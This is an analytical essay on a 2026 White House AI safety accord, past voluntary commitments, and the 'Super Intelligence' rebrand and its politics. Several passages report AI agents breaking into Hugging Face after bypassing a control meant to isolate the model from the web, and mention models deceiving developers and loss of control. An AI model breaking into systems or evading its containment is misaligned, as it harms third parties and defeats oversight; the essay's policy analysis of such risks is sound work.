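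If an AI company sets up the accord's board committee, shareholders will find it harder to complain that its directors had no oversight system at all. But the committee's records could also be used against the directors if, for example, an auditor reported eleven open internet connections and they did nothing. Shareholders would first have to learn of the report, and Delaware courts require strong proof of bad faith, so this is a remedy for extreme neglect.

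### The case for relying on the promise

Basu quotes Huang's version of the companies' case, which is the shortest: "Safety is how trust is earned." The longer version follows.

1. The companies' leaders made their promise publicly.
2. Breaking a public promise is costly.
3. People would notice if a company broke this one.
4. The promise therefore restrains the companies.

The leaders made a public promise, but reporters described its strength differently. Free Press Journal wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers of controls and audits, while Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, treated them as recommendations. "Mandates" is too strong for a text without sanctions, but the signatories did more than endorse recommendations, because they committed themselves to the steps whether or not a law followed. A bigger problem is that the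 terms are vague, so a company accused of weak controls can reply that it considers them robust.

The consequences of breaking such a promise vary widely. OpenAI reportedly broke its public promise of computing power for the superalignment team, lost both of the team's leaders and got unfavorable coverage. It still grew, and on the day of the accord it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

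The president may be a more demanding audience than the public, since he can affect a company's federal contracts and how regulators treat it. But if Huang and Amodei missed the same deadline, Amodei would have more to fear, because Huang sat beside the president at the lunch, while Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman".

The idea that people would notice a breach is the weakest part of the argument. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the signatories did not promise to publish them or even to name the auditors. A company could break the promise by hiring no auditor, which journalists could discover by asking, provided the company answered. It might instead hire a friendly firm and give it a trivial assignment, which outsiders could discover only by seeing the contract. Or it might ignore a damning report, and only the auditor, some employees and the directors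 would know.

Outsiders have usually learned of such failures by other means. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own systems. The *New York Times* saw company emails showing that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before that attack, but it published them only after the damage. California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The definition is narrow and covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A quiet login to a small firm's server would probably not qualify. The state also keeps individual reports out of public records.

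The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that reputation gives companies a reason to hire an auditor and form a committee, since a reporter can ask about either, but much less reason to pay for a thorough audit or act on unwelcome findings.

Keeping the promise would not guarantee safety either. As Deutscher points out, the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed an internal control meant to isolate it from the web.

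### Speed, flexibility and later laws

Supporters can accept all this and still prefer the accord to waiting. Congress was at an impasse in September, and the companies went from a first conversation to a signed text in about a week. But the controls were slower to follow, and the companies had no deadlines until December, nine weeks later.

A voluntary text is also easy to change, because the companies can revise their standards at a meeting. A statute written a few years ago, when legislators were hardly concerned about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, might have concentrated on the wrong dangers. Speaker Johnson made a similar point about the earlier House task force's proposals. But the companies can also weaken their standards this way, without a public vote.

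The best reply is that voluntary practice can make it easier to write laws later. Several AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California required large developers to have them, so legislators had examples to draw on when deciding what to require. The accord could similarly show legislators what outside audits cost and what they find, though legislators would learn far more if the companies published some results. But a promise can also delay a law if it persuades enough people that the problem is being dealt with.

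Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the whole approach. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Pascal is right that the public bears them, but voluntary audits can still help. An auditor who finds an open connection has made the system safer, even if the company hired the auditor only to please the president.

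### What companies did with their 2023 and 2024 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behavior before release, to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Nvidia joined that September, and in July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to join, but xAI was not among the sixteen.

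*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

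A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may have guarded its weights well and kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons. The scores therefore understate what careful but secretive companies did. They also show that two years after a public promise, outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify, but the accord's signatories did not promise to do so.

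OpenAI had the highest score for complying with the 2023 commitments, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which is a reason not to read too much into compliance.

The promises that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies, a different group from the White House sixteen, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, and the twenty include all six of the accord's signatories.

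METR counted twelve published policies, so about three in five of the companies delivered a framework. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would revise it within three months. It missed that deadline and published the finished version in August 2025. Critics noticed because xAI had promised a specific document by a specific date. The delay had no obvious effect on xAI's business.

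Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depended on their wording. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of violating the commitments. Google maintained that it was honoring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Companies that published frameworks often left out the hardest part, the capabilities that would make them pause development, although the Seoul text had asked for something very close to that. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the newer assessment with 65 criteria, found that companies generally failed to specify these capabilities, and it scored the twelve frameworks between 8 and 35 percent. The scores measure the quality of written plans, so a low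 score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, though the missing thresholds come closer to doing so.

The earlier record gives the accord's supporters some encouragement. Most of the Seoul companies published something, and many would probably not have done so by February 2025 without the promise. Companies were less reliable about keeping commitments that were expensive, vague or hard for outsiders to observe, and most of the accord's commitments fit at least one of these descriptions.

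### What the signatories have done since September

Trump did part of the follow-up himself by putting Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, as Carter reported on October 4. Little else became public for two months.

On December 3, the leaders of the administration's task force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines with them for the "four central goals" of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by December 31, with no penalty for being late. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Russian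 state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), cites the White House for the minimum standards' date of January 31, 2027.

The deadlines make the promise easier to test. In November a company without an auditor could say it was still looking, and nobody could call it late. From January 1 a reporter can ask each of the six to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

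Oddly, however, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to agree on minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. An auditor who signs a contract in December may have to renegotiate it in February or check the controls against whatever standard the company already uses.

As of December 6, no signatory appears to have publicly named an auditor for the accord or announced a new board committee to carry it out. This is not yet a breach, because the first deadline is more than three weeks away. Some companies may also have acted without announcing it. OpenAI, for example, could give the work to its existing Safety and Security Committee.

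Three proposals in Congress would replace this reliance on goodwill with a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan's bill contains no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would not have to wait for a leak. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give the owner of a hacked server a clearer claim. Congress has passed none of the three, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

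## Whether Trump's push explains the change of wording

News reports linked the new vocabulary on the October 21 earnings calls to the president, and 문 attributed it to pressure from Trump. This explanation is true only if Musk and Zuckerberg would have spoken differently without the lunch, the order and the pressure that followed. The fact that the calls came after the order is not enough to establish that.

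Trump's push could explain Musk's change of wording but not Zuckerberg's. Musk's "SI" was new, while Zuckerberg had been saying "personal superintelligence" for more than a year. Trump would still have caused Musk's change even if nobody pressured Musk and he adopted the term because he liked the president's suggestion.

EconoTimes found nothing in the records of the calls that links either man's wording to the order. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because executives rarely tell investors why they chose a word, and one who had given in to the president would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The content and timing of the two men's statements elsewhere are more informative.

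### Musk's "SI"

On the day of the lunch, Musk caught himself during his remarks alongside Trump and switched to "SI", according to the Axios report *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). By October 4 he had announced the name SpaceXSI, in reply to a follower who asked about Trump's suggestion. He also posted "No more AI / SI / It's better" beside the cover of Bostrom's book, according to *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (Novaknown, 2026).

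People correct themselves in this way when a word is not yet a habit. Musk had called his products "AI" for years, and he switched to "SI" just after Trump prescribed it for federal agencies. He very probably would not have said "SI" on Tesla's call if Trump had never proposed it.

Musk's motive is less clear. The only reason he gave was that the name is better. Siegler treats the post as a show of support for Trump, and points out that Trump gave Musk a national medal soon afterwards. But Trump gave medals to other technology executives too, and Musk renamed Twitter to X in 2023 without a president's encouragement.

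### The "enemy" post and quieter pressure

Trump's harshest words came too late to explain Musk's switch. In his October 8 post on Truth Social, he called "Super Intelligence" "highly accepted" and "more accurate", and said the White House regards people who stick to the old name as "THE ENEMY!" Musk had announced SpaceXSI at least four days earlier. The post might still have encouraged him to keep using the new term, since Tesla's call was thirteen days away.

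It is also hard to know how seriously anyone took Trump's push, since Scribner found that the White House's own AI.gov website still used "AI" that day. But when an Axios reporter asked the chatbot on America.gov about AI, it replied that the executive branch says Super Intelligence, "not the older term you used". Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, responded to Trump by joking that artificial intelligence was a term historically reserved for politicians.

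Siegler thinks executives have learned what happens to people who disappoint Trump, so his case for political pressure doesn't depend on the post. His example is Tim Cook of Apple, who had cultivated the president for years but then declined to join him on a trip abroad. Trump remarked that he had "a little problem with Tim Cook", and Cook later presented him with a golden gift in the Oval Office, in front of cameras. An executive who remembers this might adopt the president's preferred term without being asked.

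The companies' representatives declined to discuss the name on the record, but some told Axios that they generally supported it and would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government. Others did not expect it to catch on outside those settings. One source compared it to "Gulf of America", which many oil executives had adopted. Musk went further than these companies planned to by using the new name on Tesla's earnings call, which was neither a meeting with the president nor federal business.

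Trump may have thought he had a firmer commitment. *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he later said the executives had acknowledged, by signing the accord, that they would use the term. Free Press Journal found no explicit agreement to do so, and judging by its conduct, Google probably did not think it had made one.

### Executives who heard the same message

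Other executives faced the same push from Trump, and not all of them responded as Musk did. The table adds two men who had no earnings call in the October comparison, Sam Altman and Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce. Neither attended the lunch, although Altman's company, OpenAI, signed the accord.

| Executive | At the lunch | Company signed the accord | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
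| Musk | Yes | Yes | "AI or SI" to investors |
| Zuckerberg | Yes | Yes | "Personal superintelligence" to investors |
| Pichai | Yes | Yes | "AI" to investors |
| Nadella | Yes | No | "AI" to investors, "SI" in writing |
| Altman | No | Yes | "AI" on X as late as October 6 |
| Benioff | No | No | Renamed a product from AIForce to SIForce |

Attending the lunch and signing the accord were neither sufficient nor necessary for an executive to change how he talked to investors. Pichai did both and kept saying "AI", while Benioff became one of the most enthusiastic converts to "super intelligence" without doing either. Jeff Bezos also took up the term, but it is unclear whether he was at the lunch. Strange (2026), in *Bend the Knee*, lists him among the guests, as did the list that circulated that morning, but Pearl writes that he did not attend.

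Trump could still have changed Musk's wording, since the same push can persuade one executive and not another. Musk differs from Pichai in ways that might matter. He improvises in public, he can rename his businesses when he likes, and SpaceX launches rockets for the US military and NASA. The last difference probably explains the least, because Google and Microsoft also have large federal customers.

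Earnings calls may also be a poor place to look for Trump's influence. In early October, Nadella published a post of about 500 words on guarding against AI models as a company would against untrustworthy insiders. By Siegler's count, it used "Super Intelligence" four times, once in the title, and never "AI". Officials in Washington might well read such a proposal. Three weeks later, he said "AI" to financial analysts. His choices fit what the company representatives had told Axios about keeping "SI" for the government, though he may have had other reasons. If other executives also chose their words by audience, a comparison of earnings calls would understate how much Trump changed their wording.

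### Zuckerberg's older phrase

Meta's established branding is enough to explain Zuckerberg's words on the call, without Trump's push. Meta spokesman Andy Stone made this argument, saying that Zuckerberg had used the word first and pointing to the public letter of July 2025. Stone's job is to defend Meta, but the dates support his account.

Trump had said at an AI summit in Washington that same month that he couldn't stand the word "artificial," and added, "We should change the name. I actually mean that." The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* called this an open-ended request because he did not propose a replacement. Zuckerberg had sent his memo to staff about "personal superintelligence" more than three weeks before Trump's remarks.

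Zuckerberg was still promoting superintelligence in the summer of 2026. *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) covered his latest account of it on August 10, six weeks before Trump's speech to the United Nations. By then, other executives were also using the word in Washington. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described them as "flooding" the capital with competing blueprints for superintelligence, which differed on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely or from containing it. On September 29, hours before the lunch, IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) attributed the rebranding to Zuckerberg.

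Zuckerberg would almost certainly have said "personal superintelligence" on October 21 whatever Trump did. Trump's approval could still have led him to repeat a phrase he already used more often. Novaknown reports that Zuckerberg used the word repeatedly when he launched Meta's platform for businesses. A test would compare how often he said "superintelligence" and "AI" on several calls before and after September, adjusting for the length of each call. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that Trump caused it, since Meta also had new products to promote.

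Novaknown suggests that the laboratories influenced the government, which made official a word they had been using to recruit staff and raise money. The order of events is consistent with this, but there is no evidence that Trump got the word from Zuckerberg in particular. Trump was still considering "superior intelligence" when he polled his followers.

### Public distrust of "AI"

Lawler reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared the backlash against AI and data centers would hold the technology back, and that the label was part of a broader effort "to shift the narrative". Huang had begun calling data centers "superintelligence factories". eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) quoted Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, who also saw genuine concern at the White House that the backlash could "stifle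 one of the key drivers of economic growth" and hand technological dominance to China.

Bezos gave the clearest marketing reason when he told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "artificial" is unflattering, and that "nobody wants an artificial sweetener". After the lunch, Trump called "artificial" a fake word and said it made the technology sound like a hoax. Trump also seems to have disliked the word itself, since his complaint in July 2025 was about how it sounded.

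Many Americans already distrusted AI before the new name appeared. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which paid for the Gallup survey, campaigns for American technological leadership, so it had no obvious interest in finding support for a slowdown.

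Novaknown cites a more recent poll in which 68 percent backed a bill to slow AI down. Support for a bill depends heavily on how the question describes it, so that figure is a weaker measure of general attitudes than the Pew and Gallup results.

The new name had a poor start as a remedy for distrust. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term for the technology and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". The result is dated September 28, the day before Trump signed the order, so many respondents may barely have heard of the proposal. Lawler does not give the sample size. The question also measured preference, and people can prefer a familiar name without trusting what it refers to. A better test would be to ask half the sample how worried they are about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence".

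One reason to expect the second group to be more worried is that, before September 2026, many people had seen the word "superintelligence" in warnings about human extinction. An executive who wanted to calm the public could have chosen a gentler word.

Public distrust of AI explains the order better than it explains the wording on the October calls. Earnings calls are for analysts and shareholders, and most people protesting against data centers don't listen to them. Jassy and Pichai faced the same public and kept saying "AI". Musk's remark about "AI or SI" came during a discussion of unimpressive robot demonstrations, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to improve the technology's image.

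Distrust could still have contributed indirectly. If the White House promoted a new name because it was worried about the backlash, and Musk then copied the White House, both explanations would apply to him.

### A pitch to investors

By October, AI companies were spending so much that they had an obvious reason to make the product sound grander. Meta had told investors to expect capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter and turned negative in the third. Novaknown argues that such spending lasts only as long as investors believe the result will be worth it, and that the government had now officially backed the companies' word for that result. 24/7 Wall St. took a similar view of the October results.

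This probably helps explain why Zuckerberg keeps the phrase. "Personal superintelligence for everyone" describes a future product large enough to justify spending a hundred billion dollars a year, which "better AI models" does not. But this can't explain a change in October, because he had been making the same promise to investors since July 2025.

The argument is weaker for Tesla, which plainly stated the cost of its "SI" spending in its third-quarter filing and promised nothing new in return. The chief executives of Amazon and Alphabet also had enormous budgets to defend, and they did so without the new term. A wish to impress investors may have made "SI" more attractive to Musk once Trump had proposed it, but he had wanted to impress them long before September without using the abbreviation.

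### Interests in Washington and Trump's Meta shares

Meta and SpaceX had reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. Zuckerberg and Musk had lobbied him in September against an oversight body for AI. Meta had given $1 million to his inauguration, and in 2025 it agreed to pay about $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his Facebook account, most of it for his presidential library.

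Other companies had at least as much at stake. The administration had barred Anthropic from government work in March, which gave Amodei a strong motive to please the president. He signed the accord, but as of October 12 Pearl had not found him using the new term in public. Amodei had said little publicly since the lunch, so this proves nothing, though it illustrates how hard it is to predict a company's wording from its interests.

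Trump also had a financial interest in Meta. On October 8, the day of the "enemy" post, a disclosure showed that the trust holding his assets had bought Meta and SpaceX securities in August, as BNN Bloomberg's *Trump trust bought millions in Meta, SpaceX in August* (2026) reported. The trust bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta securities on August 21 (federal rules require only a range). This was the largest of 517 trades that month, according to a CNBC analysis summarized in The News International's *Trump holds millions in Meta stock* (2026). Meta's shares rose by more than 1 percent after the news.

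A president who owns Meta shares can gain from policies that help Meta, whatever the technology is called. Earlier presidents generally avoided this conflict of interest by selling their individual shares or using blind trusts or diversified funds.

The White House replied that outside institutions manage the accounts through automated systems and that neither Trump nor his family can direct a trade, according to 凤凰网's *517笔交易！特朗普8月重仓Meta、布局SpaceX债券* (2026), a Chinese summary of the disclosure. In May, however, a White House spokesman told Fortune (2026) that Trump's children managed the trust, while the Trump Organization maintained that outside institutions had sole authority over the trades. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the public can't be sure how far removed Trump is from the purchases.

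Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Zuckerberg adopted a word in return for an investment. He had been using the phrase "personal superintelligence" for more than a year before the purchase. Trump's accounts had sold between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares in February, when Zuckerberg was already using it.

The other trades don't match the executives' choice of words either. On the day the accounts bought Meta, they sold between $500,000 and $1 million of Nvidia shares, although Huang became one of the new name's keenest supporters. They had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Microsoft shares on August 10, but Nadella kept saying "AI" to investors.

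The SpaceX purchase raises a more specific concern, but about rockets rather than the name of Musk's AI business. On August 18 the accounts bought between $1 million and $5 million of the company's bonds, which mature in 2031 and pay 5.35 percent interest whether the AI business is called SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. Two days later Trump signed a space policy that SpaceX stands to benefit from, with a goal of more than a thousand launches and reentries a year by 2030.

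Suspicious timing is also easy to find in a portfolio this active. Trump's accounts made more than 21,000 trades in 2025, compared with the 86 stock trades he reported in 2017. At that rate, almost any decision he makes about AI will fall within a few weeks of his accounts buying shares in a large technology company.

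## Whether the name fits today's systems, and what it does to the debate

Trump said he renamed AI because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and because today's systems do more than imitate people. The main objection is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning that existing AI does not fit.

### The case for the name

The first complaint rests on an ambiguity in the word "artificial," which can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in an artificial flower. McCarthy and his colleagues meant the first. They wanted an abstract phrase that could bring mathematicians, psychologists and engineers together, according to eNCA. Trump told the United Nations that the name "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake."

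Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, also disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" and preferred "complex information processing". By 1969 he had given up on replacing it, writing that it might prove easier "to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

Even if "artificial" is a bad word, that doesn't justify "super", because "machine intelligence" would also remove the hint of fakery without claiming anything about ability. The case for "super" therefore depends on the second reason. In the order, Trump wrote that frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity", but a tool can do that without being more intelligent than its user, as a telescope does when it shows astronomers things no human eye could see. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told Agence France-Presse that "super intelligence" means "going beyond human intelligence",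 which is a bigger claim than Trump's reasons support.

Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, gave Giella a better defence. He thinks the term acknowledges that the industry is already moving from specialised algorithms to versatile systems. He defines superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, which makes the name partly a forecast of where AI is heading. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts make much the same point as a criticism, calling the term more aspirational than accurate.

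On December 4 Trump also defended the name by saying, "People are calling it that." Usage does determine what words mean, but federal agencies use this one because he ordered them to. When he said the same day that it "might be too super," he was using "super" to describe the technology's power, and that description could be inaccurate.

### A word for a threshold

Researchers need a short word for machines far beyond human ability, because many of the dangers they worry about begin at that level. The order makes "super intelligence" less useful for this purpose by applying it to spam filters as well. Similarly, if meteorologists called every wind a hurricane, rather than only Atlantic tropical storms with sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour, a hurricane warning would no longer help people decide whether to leave town. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates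 A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised this kind of objection the day after the United Nations speech.

Spelling does not reliably keep the two meanings apart, although the government writes two capitalised words and researchers write one. The difference cannot be heard in speech, and writers already overlook it. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor*, found that the Federal Trade Commission had put "superintelligence" in a press release where the order calls for "Super Intelligence". Giella also writes the government's term as one word.

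The name can also make ordinary purchases sound extraordinary. According to the same summary, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities. Under the order, a camera with common image recognition would count as "SI-powered", but someone who knows the word from Bostrom might imagine a machine smarter than anyone in the building.

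None of this depends on how good the best models are. If one of them became superintelligent in the research sense tomorrow, "Super Intelligence" would describe that model but not a bank's loan-scoring software. The name might be accurate for frontier models alone, and Tom's Guide reasonably asks for evidence before accepting "the upgrade". By late 2026 there was considerable evidence both for and against it.

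### Where AI outperforms people

The best evidence that the name "super intelligence" fits today's systems comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge wrote that he guided the model through the proof until it "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

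A proof of this kind is a demanding test because every mathematician who had tried the problem had failed. But it tests only one problem, and laboratories publish the proofs their models find while keeping most failed attempts private. The proofs therefore show how hard a mathematical problem AI can solve, but are little evidence of how reliably it solves them. The Riemann proof is also partly a human achievement because Alpöge guided Claude, although no human had managed it without Claude.

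Microsoft compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

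The margins are large, but the study compared against generalists, while Bostrom's standard is the best human minds. A hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists. The study also measured diagnosis from information that the simulation supplied on request, whereas a doctor has to notice that a patient is hiding something, or persuade a frightened one to have an operation.

Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). "Medical superintelligence" is close to a contradiction in the research sense of "superintelligence", because a system that surpasses doctors only at diagnosis is narrow, like AlphaFold.

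### Where it still falls short

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

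Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client would therefore have done better with the freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. Even a perfect score would not establish superintelligence, because it would show only that the agent had matched or beaten the person hired for each job, who is seldom the best in the world.

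The score is rising fast, however, so this test may soon stop being a reason to reject the name. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared, thirteen months before Anthropic's result.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the set from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

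Because the researchers started from known failures, the 86 percent does not measure how often a model errs in everyday use. It does show that a model able to do research mathematics can still misread a picture that an ordinary person would understand at a glance. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure how well a model can perform at its best and obscure how poorly it can perform at its worst.

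### Why a few superhuman fields are not enough

The research definition requires performance far above the best humans in practically every field, so a system's weak fields matter more than its average. A system that was far better than any human in sixty out of a hundred fields, but worse than a competent amateur in the other forty, would not be a superintelligence. Its average might well be superhuman, and its strong fields might be the most prestigious ones, but people would still be right to ask a person instead in the other forty.

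"Practically every" allows a few exceptions, and there is no agreed list of fields or way to count them. Someone could dismiss the errors with pictures as one exception. The freelance projects are harder to dismiss because they cover many kinds of work. Bostrom also named general wisdom and social skills as fields, and none of these four pieces of evidence tests either.

Frontier models in late 2026 are superhuman at some tasks that people find extremely hard but unreliable at some that people find easy. The name "Super Intelligence" obscures this unreliability, though "artificial intelligence" does not convey that the models are superhuman at anything.

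### Alexandr Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X on November 22, after the news of the Riemann proof, that "superintelligence is arriving." *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that how people respond over the next year would have great consequences.

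Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", or of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in which AI keeps designing better AI. He accused people in the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating the outcome as inevitable, and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

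He was using the word for something still to come and more extreme than Bostrom's definition requires. The order's definition covers spam filters that learn from examples, so in that sense super intelligence had already existed for decades when he made his announcement.

Wang also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, and his employer uses the same word to sell its "personal superintelligence". The warning and the sales pitch can both be sincere. Wang wrote that he wants technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", which is close to what Zuckerberg promised in his public letter. Drug companies also sell products they warn people about, but they have to state the dangerous dose. Zuckerberg's letter gave no test for telling the helpful superintelligence from the kind Wang fears, so a reader who sees the word in both places can't tell which kind Meta is building.

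### Two readings of a ban

On December 1, Senator Sanders urged the Senate to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

Suppose Congress did this in a single sentence, forbidding anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and left the word undefined.

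If the law used the term in its research sense, it would change little at first. A hospital could keep the software that flags possible tumours on X-rays, and a bank its fraud detector. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling their current models, since these fall short in too many fields. Difficulties would start with the next model or the one after that. A company can't be sure before training a model how capable it will be, so it would need to know how close to the legal limit it may go and who decides when a model has exceeded it. The law would be narrow and hard to enforce, but most people would recognise it as an answer to Wang's warning.

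The same sentence, read in the order's sense, would outlaw everything that federal law calls AI. The hospital would have to switch off its X-ray software, and the bank would have to go back to checking payments by hand or with fixed rules. Email providers would lose their spam filters. The government would have to shut down its chatbot on America.gov.

A court would probably never have to choose between the two meanings, because Sanders and Casar define "artificial superintelligence" in their bill, and judges normally follow a statute's own definition. The two meanings cause confusion earlier, when people are deciding whether to support the bill. A nurse who has read a federal letter about the "SI" in her hospital's scanners could reasonably fear that Sanders wants to remove it. A lobbyist could encourage that fear by saying that Sanders wants to ban what the government calls super intelligence,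 which sounds accurate. A pollster who asks whether people favour "a ban on super intelligence" would not know which ban they had in mind.

Supporters of the bill clearly had the research sense in mind. When Sanders introduced it on September 23, he asked whether people want "a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control once it became smarter than them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who backed a ban on developing superintelligence. If Scholz had been using the word in the order's sense, he would have been asking Congress to shut down his own employer.

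The bill doesn't fit either reading neatly. Besides superintelligence, it would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors also credited the models with hacking into computers, another listed trait. If their description is right, the bill would outlaw existing frontier models.

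Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but this criticism is based on the sponsors' words. There is also some independent evidence on the first trait. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable. Like Trump, the sponsors have stretched the word "superintelligence". They have used it for a future machine in their speeches, but the ban they drafted would cover present ones.

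Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It could avoid the argument over the name, because it would forbid an activity rather than a level of intelligence. But it would still need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase the September bill uses once without defining.

### Experiments on what names do

Trump evidently expects a better name to improve people's opinion of the technology. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested similar ideas, though apparently not yet with the term "super intelligence".

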